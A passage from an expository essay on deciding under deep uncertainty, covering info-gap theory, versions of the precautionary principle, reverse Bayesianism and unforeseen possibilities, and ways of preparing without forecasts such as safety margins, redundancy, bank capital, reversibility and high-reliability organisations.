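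Suppose engineers guess that a machine will vibrate 30 times a second. Mounting A works between 10 and 50 vibrations a second. Mounting B works from 0 to 200, except between 35 and 36, where it resonates. Info-gap theory gives A a robustness of 20 and B only 5. A is better if the guess is roughly right, but B is probably better if the true figure could be anything up to 200.

Defenders of info-gap theory reply that, unlike ordinary maximin, it does not require specifying the worst possible case. This is convenient, but it does not answer the objection about poor estimates. In a study covered in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied both info-gap theory and robust decision making to greenhouse-gas policy, allowing for abrupt climate change. The two methods gave similar but not identical recommendations, so Sniedovich's objection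 does not always matter in practice.

### Precaution and its own risks

The precautionary principle applies to activities that might cause serious harm when scientists have not yet established whether they do. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of the principle require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe.

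Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would apply the strong version of the precautionary principle only to risks of ruin, meaning harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be undone. They reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for such risks because the overall chance of ruin grows each time one is taken. They consider the harm from nuclear accidents mostly local and would leave it to ordinary risk management, but they would strictly limit genetically modified crops.

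Such risks add up to near-certainty only if they persist. If a risk of ruin starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Taleb and colleagues' argument about crops also depends on there being a plausible route from a modified plant to worldwide ruin, which most plant scientists dispute. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. Taleb and colleagues would answer that a short record without disasters is weak evidence about rare ones, which is true, but it is equally true of many other new technologies.

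The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. For example, slow approval of medicines protects patients from side effects but also deprives them of useful drugs. Japan's experience after the Fukushima accident supports the objection. Reactors closed, electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that the resulting deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself.

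Sunstein accepts a narrower precautionary principle for potential catastrophes whose probabilities are unknown, provided that regulators also count the costs and dangers of the precaution. His position is fairly close to that of Taleb and colleagues, but they disagree about whether a high enough cost can justify accepting a small risk of ruin. Neither version resolves cases where both acting and not acting might be catastrophic.

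### Events that nobody has thought of

All these rules compare plans across a list of possibilities, but the list may be incomplete. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson say a person is aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in a decision without further research or reflection. When Iceland built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904, officials did not consider that burning coal might warm the planet, so they were unaware of one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower. A person can also be unaware of a familiar possibility because it does not come to mind.

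Bayes' theorem cannot introduce a new possibility, because it only revises probabilities that people have already assigned. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a theory of how beliefs should change when awareness grows. The probabilities of the old possibilities shrink to make room for the new one, but their ratios stay the same:

P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Here P is the probability before the discovery and P₊ is the probability after it. Suppose investigators think that a fire started in the wiring (60%) or a heater (40%). They then realise that a battery might have started it, and give that a probability of 25%. The wiring falls to 45% and the heater to 30%, so their ratio is still 3 to 2. The theory does not explain how to choose the 25%.

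Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who was supposedly working late, entering your best friend's house, and you conclude they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you. The party would explain what you saw, so an affair now seems less likely compared with an innocent friendship. The rule therefore holds only when the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison between the old ones.

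One defence is to separate the growth in awareness from any learning that comes with it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) presents a theory in which both can happen together, and the old ratios are guaranteed to stay the same only if no ordinary learning takes place. This works well when somebody discovers a new possibility by observing it, but less well for the surprise party, where the friend offers an idea and no new facts. Steele and Stefánsson consider a separate learning step artificial in such cases.

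Planners can also try to allow for surprises in advance. A traditional method is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to the list of possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every way the world might be, but they accept a more modest one for the kinds of surprise a planner suspects they have missed. Their main example is solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight.

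Suppose that going ahead would be 10 units better than not going ahead in every case officials can describe. They also think there is a 10% chance of something unforeseen that would make going ahead 120 units worse than not going ahead. The expected advantage is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3, so they should not go ahead, even though it looks better in every case they can describe. If the surprise would make going ahead only 50 units worse, the expected advantage is +4. The estimate for the surprise has to compare the two options, because not going ahead would leave a hotter planet, which may also hold surprises.

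Planning for unknown consequences requires evaluating something nobody can describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to include a belief about the chance of discovering such consequences and a utility for them. Steele and Stefánsson interpret this utility as reflecting how much a person likes surprises in general, and would rather rely on experience, such as the unexpected harm that major new technologies have done to nature and society.

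A long record can help in estimating the probability of a new kind of event. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) connects reverse Bayesianism with the older problem of drawing objects one at a time when some may be of new kinds. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed that after *n* draws have produced *k* kinds, the probability that the next draw is a new kind is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). For the warehouse log of 200 robot faults of ten kinds, that is about 0.5%, whereas the Good–Turing estimate was 2%. The two methods differ by a factor of about four even with 200 observations, and for a plan to dim the Sun, there is no record of earlier attempts from which to make either estimate.

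Steele and Stefánsson also propose a consistency rule called awareness reflection. People's present probabilities should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have once they are aware of more possibilities, provided they expect to remain just as rational. If the fire investigators give "some other cause" 20% but expect to settle on 30% on average after thinking of more causes, they should say 30% now. Otherwise somebody could offer them a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Similarly, if problems that nobody had listed added an average of 30% to the costs of a builder's last ten projects, the next budget should include about 30% for unlisted problems.

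### Preparing without a forecast

Some protection works against many different events, so planners can justify it without naming any of them. They still have to decide how much of it to put in place.

The simplest way to plan without knowing the probabilities is to add a safety margin. Aircraft rules generally require a structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. The margin helps whether the extra load comes from a violent gust or an error in the calculations, but it adds weight to every flight. When a Japanese electricity company planned the Onagawa nuclear plant, surveys suggested a tsunami of about 3 metres. The company built the plant 14.8 metres above the sea, and in 2011 the plant survived a tsunami of about 13 metres. This example was picked with hindsight, however, and plants whose owners paid for extra height they never needed get little attention.

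Redundancy, or having more than one way to do a job, helps much less when a single cause can make every way fail. Two pumps that each have a 1% chance of failing will both fail 1 time in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but about 1 time in 900 if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami disabled all but one of the emergency diesel generators. The remaining generator, which was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground, kept two of the six reactors safe.

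Some of the best evidence on the costs of spare capacity comes from banking. Banks hold capital to absorb losses, whatever causes them. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, estimated that raising capital from 7% to 8% of risk-weighted assets would cut the yearly probability of a banking crisis from 4.6% to 3.0%. It put the cost at about 0.09% of economic output a year. On those figures, the extra capital is worthwhile if a crisis costs more than about 6% of a year's output, and most estimates are far higher. Going from 10% to 11% would cut the probability only from 1.4% to 1.0%, so a crisis would have to cost about 22% of a year's output to justify the increase. The committee's figures are based on past crises and might not hold for a new kind of crisis.

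Reversible choices limit the damage from mistakes nobody foresaw. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, poisoned native predators, and spread across the north of the country, and nobody has been able to remove them. A trial in an enclosure would have been easy to end. However, trials delay the benefits of sound projects and can miss harm that appears slowly or only on a large scale.

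Organisations can also become better at noticing and handling surprises. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which had few serious accidents despite dangerous work. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits these organisations share: staff treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, watch the work closely, practise recovering from errors, and let the person who knows most about a problem make the decision. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing.

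The studies are weak evidence that these habits prevent accidents, because the researchers chose organisations that were already successful. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the American nuclear forces, which also had an excellent record, and found many near misses, some caused by the safeguards themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them.

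Hospitals have tested one such practice, the medical emergency team, which comes whenever staff are worried about a patient, whatever the cause. The MERIT study (2005), a randomised trial, introduced these teams in 12 of 23 Australian hospitals. Emergency calls became almost three times as common as in the other hospitals, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was about the same, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without. Staff often failed to call the team even when a patient met the criteria for a call. Later reviews found fewer cardiac arrests in hospitals with such teams, though mostly from weaker studies that compared the same hospitals before and after the teams were introduced.
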